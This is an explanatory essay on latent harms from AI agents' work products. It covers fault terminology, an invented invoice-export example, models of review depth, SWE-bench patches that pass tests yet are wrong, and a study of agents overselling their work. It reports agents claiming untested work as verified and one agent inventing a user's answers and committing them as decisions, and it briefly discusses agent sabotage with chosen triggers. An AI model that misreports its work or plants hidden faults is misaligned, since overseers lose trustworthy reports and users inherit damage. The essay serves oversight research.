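# Latent harms from AI agent work that surface long after the task ends

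## What a latent harm is and when it begins

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for example by editing files or running code. The result is a work product, such as a program, a document, a dataset or a research result. A latent harm is damage that the work product causes later, often long after someone has accepted it. The cause is already present at acceptance. Software written by people has always contained defects that do nothing for years, and much of the vocabulary for them comes from engineers who have studied computer failures since the early 1980s.

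### Delegated tasks and how people check them

A user delegates more by giving an agent a task than by asking a chatbot a question, because the agent chooses the procedure as well as doing the work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes an agent as a large language model joined to an "action layer". The model turns the user's goal into a plan, and the action layer carries out the plan using files, databases and outside services. Passi and Singh call the space between the request and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. They expect failures in this gap to become less common as agents improve, but not to disappear.

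Programming offers a well-documented case. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, runs a coding agent called Copilot. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works in its own temporary computing environment for at most 59 minutes a session. There it can explore a project's code, change it and run automated tests. Nobody has to watch it, because it works in the background and then requests a review, according to GitHub's *Ask Copilot coding agent to make changes in any pull request* (2025).

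The changes reach the project in stages. A commit is a saved set of edits, with a record of who made them and when. Commits collect on a branch, which is a parallel version of the project. A pull request is a proposal to merge those commits, which means applying the changes from one branch to another so that they become part of the project. Static analysis tools inspect code automatically for suspect patterns without running it. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

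Under live supervision, a person or system watches an agent while it works and can step in. In an after-the-fact review, someone checks the work product, or the record of the work, once the task is done. That record can be long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which the five cooperating agents that make up Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

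In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) make a similar distinction between control and oversight. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight mostly happens afterwards and aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. Manheim and Homewood add that the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An inspector at the end of a factory line is either an outside reviewer of the line or part of a larger system that rejects bad products. Similarly, a developer who reads a pull request before merging it is reviewing the agent's task after the fact, but before the code can harm the project's users.

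Either kind of check can take place and still miss a fault. Manheim and Homewood note that an audit of logs is effective only if the procedure can identify what happened. Depth of review is the probability that a check finds a fault of a given kind if the fault is there. It varies with the kind of fault, so a spelling checker is a deep check for misspelt words but useless for wrong dates. For harms that surface late, depth may matter more than the timing of the check. Dependability engineers have long used a similar measure called "coverage", which Shin and Lee (1984), in *Error Detection Process*, define as the probability of detecting an error that an arbitrary fault has induced.

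In one of Passi and Singh's laboratory cases, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies, but the agent used one heavily labelled fly as a proxy for the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group mean, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reconstructed how the agent had reached the number. With a less typical fly, the same procedure would have given a wrong result.

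### From fault to failure

The fly analysis contained a defect but still produced an acceptable answer, so a defect and a bad result need separate names. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a chain with three main terms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong total in memory. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, such as the line of code that computed the total incorrectly.

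The definition includes the word "adjudged" because one can always ask for a cause behind the cause, such as why the programmer made the mistake. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001), the forerunner of the taxonomy, notes that the concept of a fault serves to stop this recursion, and that the stopping point depends on the viewpoint. A maintenance engineer and a chip physicist may name different faults for the same breakdown. For late harm from an agent's work, it is useful to stop at the work product rather than trace the cause back to the model's training or the user's instructions, because the work product remains after the task and somebody can still repair it.

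A fault is dormant as long as it produces no error, and active once it does. Avižienis and colleagues call the input that makes the difference the activation pattern. "Trigger" is a plainer and somewhat broader word for it, covering the input, date, load, later change or attacker that turns a latent fault into a failure. The chain then runs:

fault → (trigger) → error → (propagation) → failure → fault for the next system

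An error does not always reach the program's output. The program may overwrite the wrong value before using it, or may never use it. If the error reaches the output, the component fails, and its failure acts as an external fault on whatever depends on it, where the chain starts again. Damage can therefore appear several systems away from the line of code that caused it.

How long a fault stays dormant varies widely. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, which engineers can activate at will, from elusive ones, whose activation they cannot systematically reproduce. They hold that most development faults left in large, complex software are elusive, because activation depends on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. A test exposes a fault only if its inputs include the trigger. Static analysis can find a fault without triggering it, but only if its rules flag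 the faulty pattern.

A fault can also lie in the specification, the description of what the system should do. The product then meets the specification but is still wrong for its users, who may recognise the failure only by its consequences. Some failures are "unsignaled", meaning that no warning appears when the service goes wrong.

Older papers define "latent" differently. Shin and Lee apply it to a fault that does not harm normal operations. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant and use "latent" for errors that are present but undetected. For agent work, it makes sense to cover both by defining a latent fault as a defect in a work product that has not yet caused a visible failure.

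### An invented example: the invoice export

In an invented example, a company in New York asks an agent to write a program that sends each month's invoices to the accounting system. The company's database records invoice times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is five hours ahead of New York in winter and four in summer. The program selects invoices from midnight UTC on the first of the month until midnight UTC on the first of the next, so its December ends at 7 p.m. New York time on the 31st. The agent's tests use invoices issued around noon, and every test passes. On 12 March a developer reads the pull request, sees an ordinary date comparison and merges it.

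The nine exports for March to November are correct because nobody at the company sends invoices late in the evening on the last day of those months. On 31 December the staff stay late to finish their billing before the year closes, and between seven and ten o'clock they issue 40 invoices worth $310,000. The December export runs on 2 January and omits them, and the bookkeeper closes the year that day with income $310,000 too low. Nothing crashes, every invoice is still in the database, and the missing 40 will appear in January's export. An outside auditor notices the gap on 24 February while comparing invoice dates with the ledger.

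The fault is that the program sets the month boundary in UTC. The trigger is a run of the export after an invoice has been issued in the last hours of the month, New York time. The error is the program's internal list of December invoices, which is missing 40 entries, and the failure is the incomplete file it sends out. That file is an external fault for the accounting system, where it causes a second failure, the misstated annual accounts.

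Crossing the year end also made the damage larger. If the same invoices had slipped from July into August, two monthly figures would have been wrong, but the annual total would have been right. The company asked for "each month's invoices" without saying which time zone determines when a month ends, so an investigator could reasonably find fault with the request as well as the code.

### Four marks on a timeline

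Four dates are worth recording in a case like this: when the fault entered the work product, when the task ended, when the first harm occurred and when someone recognised the fault. The time to harm is the time from the introduction of the fault to the first harm, and the time to detection is the time from its introduction to its recognition. For the invoice export, these were 296 and 349 days, so the accounts were wrong for 53 days before anyone knew. The table shows this case alongside two others, all of them invented.

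| Invented case | Fault introduced | Task ended | First harm | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent runs a wrong command that deletes a live database | 12 March, 10:20 | 12 March, 10:40 | 12 March, 10:20 | 12 March, 10:21 |
| An agent opens a server to the internet, and an intruder copies customer records | 12 March, 10:20 | 12 March, 10:40 | 12 March, 10:25 | 3 August |
| An agent writes the invoice export | 12 March, 10:20 | 12 March, 10:40 | 2 January | 24 February |

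People discovered the harm from the deleted database almost as soon as it happened. The intrusion also did its harm at once, and a suitable monitor could have detected it during the task, but nobody noticed for almost five months. The invoice export caused no damage while the agent worked or for more than nine months afterwards. To catch the problem, a supervisor watching live would have had to recognise the fault in the same line of code that the developer read in the pull request. This kind of delayed harm is the main concern with work products that outlive the task.

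The last two marks, harm and detection, can also occur in the opposite order. If a reviewer finds the fault before the trigger arrives, repairing it prevents the harm. At any time between 12 March and the end of December, someone could have tested the export with an invoice issued at nine in the evening on the last day of a month and found the fault in time to prevent the company's misstated accounts.

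Forty years ago, Shin and Lee divided a similar period into "fault latency", the time from fault to error, and "error latency", the time from error to detection. Their model concerns hardware and assumes that the system has no design faults, so its results do not carry over to code written by agents. Its definition of an "unreliable result" is still useful. A process ends with one if, when it completes, there is at least one error that the system has not detected. An agent's task can end with a problem that is even harder to notice, a fault in the work product that has not yet caused an error.

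Some of these marks are easier to date than others. In another paper, Shin and Lee note that nobody can directly observe the moment when a fault generates an error, and that earlier researchers had therefore dealt only with the sum of the two latencies. Agent-written code poses a similar problem. The commit history usually dates the fault, and a bug report or an auditor's letter dates the detection, but someone has to reconstruct when the first harm occurred. Time to detection is therefore easier to measure. However, faults that nobody has found yet have no detection date, so an average over the known cases will tend to be too short.

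### What triggers each kind of fault

Subtly wrong code, like the invoice export, fails when it encounters an input, a date, a load or a later change to the surrounding system that its checks didn't cover. A security vulnerability does harm when an attacker uses it. Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. Until an attack, the program may work correctly for every honest user. Corrupted data, including a document or research result with false content, does harm when a person bases a decision on it or another program uses it in a computation. Sabotage is a fault that the agent, or someone steering it, introduces on purpose, and the saboteur can choose what triggers it.

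The standard example of a chosen trigger is the logic bomb, malicious code that stays dormant until a condition its programmer has set is met, such as a date. Testing a wider range of inputs has some chance of triggering an accidental fault, because nobody selected its trigger, but a saboteur who knows the tests can pick a condition outside them. The finished code may not show whether a fault was deliberate. A month boundary in UTC would misstate the New York company's accounts by the same $310,000 whether the agent had overlooked the time zone or exploited it, so an investigator would have to examine the record of how the agent wrote the code to find out which.

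## When the depth of a review matters more than its timing

Testing the invoice export with a late-evening invoice would have prevented the damage even in October, seven months after the developer read the code and missed the fault. This suggests that for harms that surface late, the depth of a review matters more than whether it happens during or after the agent's work. The claim has limits, because no later review can prevent damage already done. A small calculation shows roughly where those limits lie.

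### One fault and one review

The model is an invented illustration, and its numbers do not come from measurements. An agent leaves a single fault in a work product on day 0. The trigger is equally likely to come on any day if it has not come already, and the average wait for it is m days. The probability that it has come by day x is

F(x) = 1 − e^(−x/m)

On day t somebody reviews the product. The review finds the fault with probability d, its depth, and the reviewer repairs a fault as soon as the review finds it. Harm by a later day T can then happen in two ways. Either the trigger comes before the review, or the review misses the fault and the trigger comes between the review and day T:

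P(harm by T) = F(t) + (1 − d) × (F(T) − F(t))

The table gives the chance of harm within a year (T = 365) for a shallow review that finds 10% of such faults and a deep one that finds 60%.

| Review | Average wait of 200 days | Average wait of 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | almost 100% |
| Shallow, day 1 | 76% | 92% |
| Shallow, day 14 | 76% | 99% |
| Deep, day 1 | 34% | 51% |
| Deep, day 14 | 38% | 96% |

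If the trigger for a harm takes 200 days on average to occur, a deep review after two weeks leaves half as much risk as a shallow review on the first day. If the trigger takes five days on average, the shallow review leaves slightly less risk.

A review lowers the chance of harm by d × (F(T) − F(t)), its depth multiplied by the chance that the trigger comes after the review but before the end of the year. With the long wait, that chance is 83% for a review on day 1 and 77% for one on day 14, so the later review prevents more harm because it is six times as deep. With the short wait, the chance drops from 82% to 6%, a factor of more than 13, which outweighs the sixfold gain in depth.

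Over a long period, a deep review beats a shallow one if its extra delay is shorter than m × ln(d₂/d₁), where m is the average wait before a harm surfaces, d₂ is the greater depth and d₁ is the smaller. For depths of 60% and 10%, the logarithm is about 1.8, so a 13-day delay breaks even when the average wait is about seven days. When the average wait is 200 days, the one-year limit narrows the margin a little, but a deep review done by about day 240 still does better than a shallow one done on day 1.

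Live supervision corresponds to t = 0. Moving the review from day 1 to day 0 changes the 200-day figures by less than half a percentage point. But when an agent deletes a live database, the harm follows almost immediately, so only a check before or during the action can help. An earlier review is always at least as good as a later one of equal depth, so waiting makes sense only if it allows a deeper review. For example, a reviewer may need a week to assemble a year of realistic invoices and run the export on them.

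Maintenance engineers have used a similar model since the 1980s. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) builds on the "delay time" model of Christer (1982) and of Christer and Waller (1984), in which delay time is the period between the appearance of a hidden defect and the failure. The paper also describes imperfect maintenance, where a service visit makes a machine as good as new with probability p and otherwise leaves it as bad as before. A review of depth d affects a work product with one fault in the same way.

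Real triggers do not always arrive at a steady rate. The invoice export's trigger was a fixed calendar date, so a review on 13 March would have been as useful as one on 1 December, while a review on 3 January would have been too late for the annual accounts. But nobody at the company knew the date, which is a reason to hold a deep review soon even when the average wait is probably long.

### Repeating a shallow check

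A team with only a shallow check might try to compensate by running it often. If each check has a 10% chance of finding a fault, independently of the others, ten checks have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding it, slightly more than the deep review in the table.

But a detection rate of 10% can also mean that the check detects the same tenth of faults every time and always misses the rest. Ten runs then find no more faults than one. Automated tests come close to this because every run uses the same inputs. The invoice export's tests used invoices issued around noon, so they would have passed every night of the year.

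Many checks probably fall between these cases. If a check can detect only a fifth of all faults and catches each of those half the time, one run catches 10% of faults, two runs catch 15%, and ten catch just under 20%. A single run would not distinguish this check from the ten-percent checks above, so a measured detection rate does not by itself show how much repetition would add.

An industrial emergency shutdown system sits idle until somebody needs it, so technicians test it at intervals to look for hidden faults. The trade article *Safety* defines "proof test coverage" as the fraction of dangerous undetected failures that such a test can find. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a set of slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, treats the faults that a test can reveal separately from those it cannot. Faults that the test cannot reveal may stay hidden for the system's whole life, unless a real emergency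 exposes them or an overhaul renews the system completely.

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives a formula for the average probability that a safety device fails when needed, which is roughly its rate of dangerous faults multiplied by half the interval between tests. For example, a device might have 0.02 dangerous faults a year, a working life of ten years and an annual test that detects 70% of those faults. The detectable faults would contribute 0.7% to the probability of failure, and the others, which go undetected until the end of the device's life, would contribute 3%. Monthly tests would cut the total only from 3.7% to 3.1%, while an annual test that detects 90% of the faults would cut it to 1.9%.

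Human reviewers also show diminishing returns, though less starkly. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research in which two inspectors performed as well as a larger group. In the paper's own analysis of six projects, including Linux and the Apache web server, reviews with twice as many reviewers had 46% more issues discussed. Those issues may include questions and false alarms as well as real defects, and contentious changes may attract more reviewers. Even so, the second reader seems to contribute less than the first, as one would expect if readers miss some of the same things. A repeat check is more likely to help if it differs from the earlier one, for example by using evening invoices or a reader who knows how the accounts department closes a year.

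### The cost of a late repair

In the model, repairing a fault takes no work, no matter when it is done. In practice, people build on faulty work until someone repairs it. Other programs may come to depend on the export's files, and managers may plan around its monthly totals, so a correction in December could take much more work than one in March.

Many software engineers believe that this effect is very large. The best-known evidence comes from studies of large projects in the 1970s at IBM, GTE, TRW and Bell Labs. These studies found rather consistently that a change after delivery cost about 100 times as much as a change while a team was still writing the requirements. Barry Boehm made the results famous in his 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics* and returns to them in *How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, a chapter published by O'Reilly.

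Critics doubt that these studies support a general law. Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book on dubious claims in software engineering, says the evidence behind Boehm's curve meets no reasonable standard of research. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), he found that one of the underlying studies showed the opposite, by two to one. Another popular chart with the same hundredfold ratio cites an "IBM Systems Science Institute". Slashdot's *Everyone Cites That 'Bugs Are 100x More Expensive To Fix in Production'* (2021) reports Bossavit's conclusion that the institute was an internal training programme for employees and that no data behind the chart is available.

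In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues ran a more direct test. They first followed the citations and found that nearly all led back to Boehm's book or related works. One later report listed nine supposed studies of the cost of errors, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples. They then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their working time in minutes and the phases in which each defect arose and was removed.

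The median time to fix a coding defect was 10 minutes in code review, 13 in system testing and 16 in acceptance testing, where users try the product. For defects in the requirements, the median was 13 minutes in a requirements review and 24 in system testing. The slowest tenth of those requirements repairs took at least 42 minutes in review and at least 126 in system testing. The only statistically significant difference was a threefold rise in the time to fix planning errors that developers found only in unit testing, when they test individual parts of the program.

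Greg Wilson had taught Boehm's curve for over twenty years before he changed his mind and wrote that it "ain't so", in a review with the same title as the study (Wilson, 2021). That goes further than Menzies and colleagues, who claim only that the effect does not always hold and suggest that it may persist in very large systems. Their median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six, and all the projects used the same disciplined development process. Most importantly for latent faults, the data stop at delivery. They show that a defect need not become much harder to remove during a few weeks of development, but they provide little evidence about code that thousands of people have relied on for two years.

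If the harm would cost 100 times as much as a repair on day 1, and the average wait for the trigger is 200 days, the deep review on day 14 has the lower expected cost unless a repair on that day costs about 68 times as much as on day 1. This calculation leaves out repairs made after the harm. A hundredfold rise in repair cost would therefore reverse the model's result, though a threefold rise would not. But Boehm's ratio compares changing a requirements document with changing delivered software, which is a much bigger step than reviewing finished code two weeks later.

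### What a later reviewer can still see

Another objection is that depth may decline with time, because the person who requested the work may forget why an odd condition was there or what the program was supposed to do in an unusual case. In the 200-day example, the depth of the day 14 review could fall from 60% to about 11% before it became no better than a shallow review on day 1. That is a wide margin, but because people forget, a team that could do an equally deep review today has no reason to put it off.

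Waiting can also make the review a bigger job. Rigby and colleagues describe traditional inspections in which developers worked for months before anyone examined the result. The inspectors then faced a large, unfamiliar product and often prepared badly. In the open-source projects, by contrast, the median change under review was between 11 and 35 lines, and the first response typically came within hours. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* cites a 2019 study by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli in which reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on long, complex ones. An agent that produces thousands of lines before anyone looks at them may therefore get a shallow review because there is too much to read. Splitting the task into small pull requests would help, and it wouldn't require anyone to watch the agent work.

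Studies of human programmers allow a rough comparison of timing with depth. Reviewers traditionally inspected code together in meetings. Rigby and colleagues report an industrial experiment by Perry and others (2002) in which reviewers who read the code separately, in their own time, found as many defects as those who met. They also cite Porter and others (1998), who found that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of the number of defects found, while changes to the procedure made a negligible difference. Both results favour depth over scheduling, but they concern code that was already written, so neither compares a later reader with a supervisor who watches the author at work.

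The evidence is more mixed on whether to review code before or after it enters a project. Some open-source projects let trusted developers commit changes before review. Rigby and colleagues found that reviewers discussed fewer issues after a commit than before one on all four projects in their study that used both procedures. On Apache the difference was about a quarter, after allowing for factors such as the author's experience and the size of the change. Developers may commit directly when they consider a change safe, which would explain part of the gap. In the same analysis, expertise also had only a small effect on the number of issues discussed. In *Comparing pre‐commit reviews and post‐commit reviews using process simulation*, Baum, Kortum and colleagues (2017) simulated both procedures and concluded that the better choice depends on the context, with no practically relevant difference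 in many situations.

Clearer evidence against delay comes from the open-source projects, where only 2% to 3% of the issues that reviewers raised after a commit came up more than a week later. A team that plans a deep review for next month may never hold it.

A reviewer with a complete record of an agent's work can look for the same skipped steps as a live supervisor, including those that the finished product may not show, and can reread the difficult parts. In the fruit-fly case, the researchers found such a shortcut after the task by reconstructing the agent's procedure.

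Watching an agent live has an advantage when the record has gaps. GitHub's agent works in a temporary environment, so a test result that wasn't logged may be unavailable a week later. In such a case, the timing of a review determines how deep it can go. Keeping a fuller record removes much of the advantage of watching live, although only a live supervisor can stop the agent before it takes a harmful step.

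### Christiano's low-stakes condition

So far the question has been how to find one fault in one product. AI developers can also retrain a model on its mistakes so that it makes fewer in future. In *Low stakes alignment*, an essay on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), Paul Christiano (2021) described a condition under which this kind of correction could work.

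Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers then do not have to foresee every unusual input. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining adapts it before anything irreversible happens. Christiano assumes low stakes to separate one part of alignment, finding a good objective to train on, from the problem of preventing catastrophes.

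In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most value that can depend on a single decision, assuming that the system behaves well from then on, and k is the latency, the number of steps before the system's training can take account of a given decision. After N decisions, the total loss compared with a well-aligned system should grow no faster than ρk√N, so the average loss per decision shrinks as N grows. Christiano notes that a guarantee of this form is known only for a mathematically convenient class of problems. That class excludes neural networks, so he offers an informal argument for them. The bound is useful only if ρk, the total damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

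Latent faults are a problem for k. Retraining on a decision helps only if somebody knows whether the decision was good, and for the invoice export, finding out took 349 days. Suppose an agent writes ten programs a week that sort records by month, and sets the month boundary in UTC every time. If an auditor takes as long to notice the first mistake, the agent will have made it about 500 times by then. Even a developer who can retrain the model overnight can't start until almost a year after the first mistake.

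Retraining also changes only the model's future work. The 500 programs remain in use, and each needs its own repair. Because they share a trigger, many of them could fail on the same night, so losses that look small individually may occur together.

Christiano writes that even in a low-stakes world things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which humans can understand. He also concedes that the best decision may depend on facts that no feedback will reveal for years. He therefore asks only that the system do as well in expectation as an aligned one would, given what is known at the time, even if some decisions later turn out badly.

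To train a system towards that aim, someone has to predict the consequences of a work product. A shallow review gives a poor estimate because the invoice export looks correct in it. A deep review can provide the missing feedback before the damage occurs. Testing the first program with one late-evening invoice would have exposed the UTC boundary problem before the agent wrote the other 499.

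## How subtly wrong code passes its checks

A passing test shows only that the code is right for the inputs the test used. The invoice export, for example, was right for invoices issued around noon. Agents can write wrong code that passes its tests in several other ways, and most of them are on record in public software projects.

### Tests that cover part of the request

Many of the best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and a copy of the project from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of edits). The benchmark runs tests that the agent cannot see, taken from the pull request in which human developers solved the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems screened by human developers, so scores on it are now mostly of historical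 interest. The faulty patches are still useful to study because each can be compared with a human solution.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a patch for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates, but when a user switched off automatic evaluation, it also refused points with whole-number coordinates. A tool called CodeStory stopped the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off. The example in the bug report then worked and the tests passed, but SymPy would now accept imaginary coordinates when evaluation was off. The human developers corrected the check instead. A test could distinguish the two patches only by switching evaluation off and supplying an imaginary coordinate, and none of the benchmark's tests did both.

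Another CodeStory patch changed how Django, a framework for building websites, encodes a visitor's session data. The patch passed SWE-bench's tests, but the new encoder's output was incompatible with the existing decoder. Django already had a test that would have caught this. SWE-bench did not run it because the benchmark used only the test files that the human developers had changed when they solved the problem.

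This problem is older than language models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Martinez and others examined 84 patches from earlier automatic repair programs. All 84 passed their tests, but only 11 were correct.

### Lines that no test runs

Python looks up a name inside a function only when it reaches the line that uses it. A function can therefore refer to a variable that does not exist, and the program will run normally until it reaches that line. The error handling in one SymPy patch that Wang and colleagues examined was supposed to catch a particular type of error, but the name of that type was undefined at that point in the code. No test caused an error there, so the patch passed.

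In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis on about 300,000 commits signed by AI coding tools and found similar faults in published software. One was in Firecrawl, a popular tool for extracting text from websites. Devin, a coding agent, edited a function to pass on a setting named "cache" that the function neither received nor defined. Anyone who called the function would get an error, but people could use the rest of Firecrawl without noticing. The commit's title describes the edit as undoing accidental changes to the same setting, so Devin seems to have introduced the fault during a repair.

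The maintainer removed the undefined name after 42 days, although a single call to the function would have exposed it at any time. The title of the repair commit mentions a different problem, an undefined-name error that occurred while the software was loading, so the maintainer may have found Devin's mistake while fixing something else. The title is only weak evidence for that.

The second case comes from librealsense, a library for Intel's depth cameras. In a script that tests the cameras' frame rates, GitHub's Copilot replaced fixed numbers with named constants, which usually makes code easier to read. But Copilot never defined one of the constants, the number of seconds to wait while a camera starts up. More than three weeks later, the maintainer added the missing line, which set the wait to three seconds.

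The title of that repair refers to the project's weekly automated test run. If the script ran only then, the maintainers had three or four chances to see it fail before the repair. The faulty script was itself a test, and until somebody repaired it, it would have stopped with an error at that line, so the project was missing part of its check on frame rates.

Catching either fault did not take a clever reviewer. Liu and colleagues used Pylint, a common static analysis program for Python, to look for undefined names and counted 23,856 reports of them. Some will be false alarms, since about 14% of the issues of all types that they checked by hand were not real. Still, this automatic check takes seconds and can find undefined names on lines that a test suite never runs.

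### Errors that disappear

ArchiveBox, the third project, saves copies of web pages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rewrote the part that loads information about saved pages from files. The new code ignored any error that occurred while the program was reading a file. That could be reasonable for a file that is allowed to be missing, but the program would also continue without the data or a warning if the file was damaged, permission was refused, or the same few lines contained a programming mistake.

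An overly broad error handler can hide failures from tests as well as from users. A test with a healthy file passes because no error occurs, and a test with a damaged file also passes if it checks only that the program does not crash. The handler turns a failure that would have produced an error message into what Avižienis and colleagues call an unsignaled failure. The first symptom might be a missing record that somebody looks for months later. Such handlers were the most common pattern in Liu and colleagues' data, with 41,374 instances, although many of them may never hide anything important.

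The faulty ArchiveBox handler lasted only a few hours, apparently because a reviewer examined the new lines straight away. According to its title, the repair commit addressed review comments from cubic-dev-ai, an automated code reviewer. This fault would have been the hardest of the three to notice from the program's behaviour, because it would never have caused an error message. The other two would have produced an obvious error on the first run, but they lasted for weeks because nobody ran the code, or nobody acted on the result.

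How long each fault lasted therefore seems to have depended on how soon the code went through a check that could detect it. Liu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases can't show how common the pattern is. They fit the idea that how deeply a check examines the code matters more than when the check happens. All three checks came after the agent had written the code, and a person watching Devin or Copilot type an undefined name could easily have missed it.

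### One misreading in both the code and the tests

Human developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench. In everyday work, an agent often writes the tests for its own code. If it has misunderstood the request, the code and the tests can both reflect the same misunderstanding.

Suppose the agent that wrote the invoice export had also tested the boundary between months. It assumes that December ends at midnight UTC, so it would have written a test requiring an invoice issued at 2 a.m. UTC on 1 January to appear in January's export. The program would have passed, but the test would have been wrong, because in New York that invoice was issued at 9 p.m. on 31 December.

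This test uses the input that triggers the fault but doesn't expose the fault. Teams often measure test coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, but the faulty line would count as covered. The test could even hinder a repair, because a developer who later corrected the time zone would see it fail and might conclude that the correction was the mistake.

It is unclear how often this happens. The SWE-bench studies cannot show it because their agents neither wrote nor saw the tests that decided whether a patch passed. Having a second person write the tests would help if that person understood the request differently, but a vague request can mislead both the tester and whoever wrote the code. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file. CodeStory's patch allowed saving by discarding the figure's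 link to its drawing surface, and the link was still missing when a user reopened the figure. With the human patch, the link was available after reopening. The problem description didn't specify whether the link should be available, so the researchers could not decide if CodeStory's patch was wrong.

### How often a passing patch is wrong

Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches that three tools wrote for SWE-bench Verified and that the benchmark accepted. They ran all of each project's tests, including those the benchmark leaves out, and found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the human solution passed.

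They then built PatchDiff, a program that uses a language model to write tests that pass with one of two patches and fail with the other. It found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the human solution in some situation. For more than four-fifths of these, running all the existing tests would not have exposed the difference.

A patch can behave differently without being wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and four to be correct, and did not have enough information to judge the other 51. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 solved the reported problem but broke something else, as the SymPy patch did. Six worked for only some of the relevant inputs. Eight of the 22 were wrong because they included changes that the human developers had not made at all.

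If 22 in 77 is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 had failed the existing tests without PatchDiff detecting a difference. Adding the two groups, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the patches the benchmark had accepted are wrong. This estimate treats every unsettled patch as correct. If all the unsettled patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

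PatchDiff needs a correct solution for comparison, and a team that has just given an agent a new task doesn't have one, so it has to rely on its tests and on people who know the project. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a study by METR, a nonprofit research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. They came from three of the benchmark's projects, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch.

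Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the models' test pass rate. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

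The two figures, half and 11%, count different things. METR's maintainers could refuse a patch for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem, but also for being untidy or ignoring the project's conventions. An untidy patch may be a nuisance for years without giving a wrong result. Wang and colleagues counted only wrong behaviour, so their figure is the closer measure of latent faults, although a maintainer who knows the project may recognise mistakes that no comparison of two patches would reveal.

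Both results also come from older systems. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and METR found that it improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. The agents got one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after comments. METR expects better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems.

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that is just as good. In a small check, METR found this in one of 27 problems. A stricter test suite may therefore require details that don't matter and still omit an input that does.

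### Reports that claim more than the agent checked

A developer reviewing an agent's pull request often reads the agent's summary first. If the agent reports in it that all tests passed, the developer has less reason to run them, so a false summary can make the review less thorough.

Researchers measured such claims in 2026 using SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between people and coding agents. They found severe "overselling" in 1.8% of the sessions. An agent oversells, intentionally or not, if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly tested than the record supports.

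A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged the transcripts according to written instructions. It collected the agent's claims about what it had done and what worked, then searched the transcript for evidence, such as test output. A claim counted as overselling if the evidence contradicted it, or if the agent said it had verified something it had never tried. An agent that admitted a specific gap, for example that it could not open the page in a browser, had not oversold that point. A correction later in the session did not cancel an earlier false claim.

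The judge could call a case severe if the claim had serious consequences, for example by concealing that untested code was already live or that data was gone for good. It could also do so if the agent's conduct was flagrant, as when the agent invented a result or its own reasoning showed that it knew a test had failed. To reduce false alarms, the researchers had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe finding, and they reviewed the disagreements themselves.

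In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a product and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up an answer to every question and committed a file of "decisions" the user had never made. The user noticed only because no questions had appeared. If the user had missed this, other agents could have built the product on the invented answers.

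In a milder case, the agent listed a website's new menu link under "Verified working", although it had not been able to log in and see the menu. The judge did not count this as severe because the user could check the claim in a few seconds.

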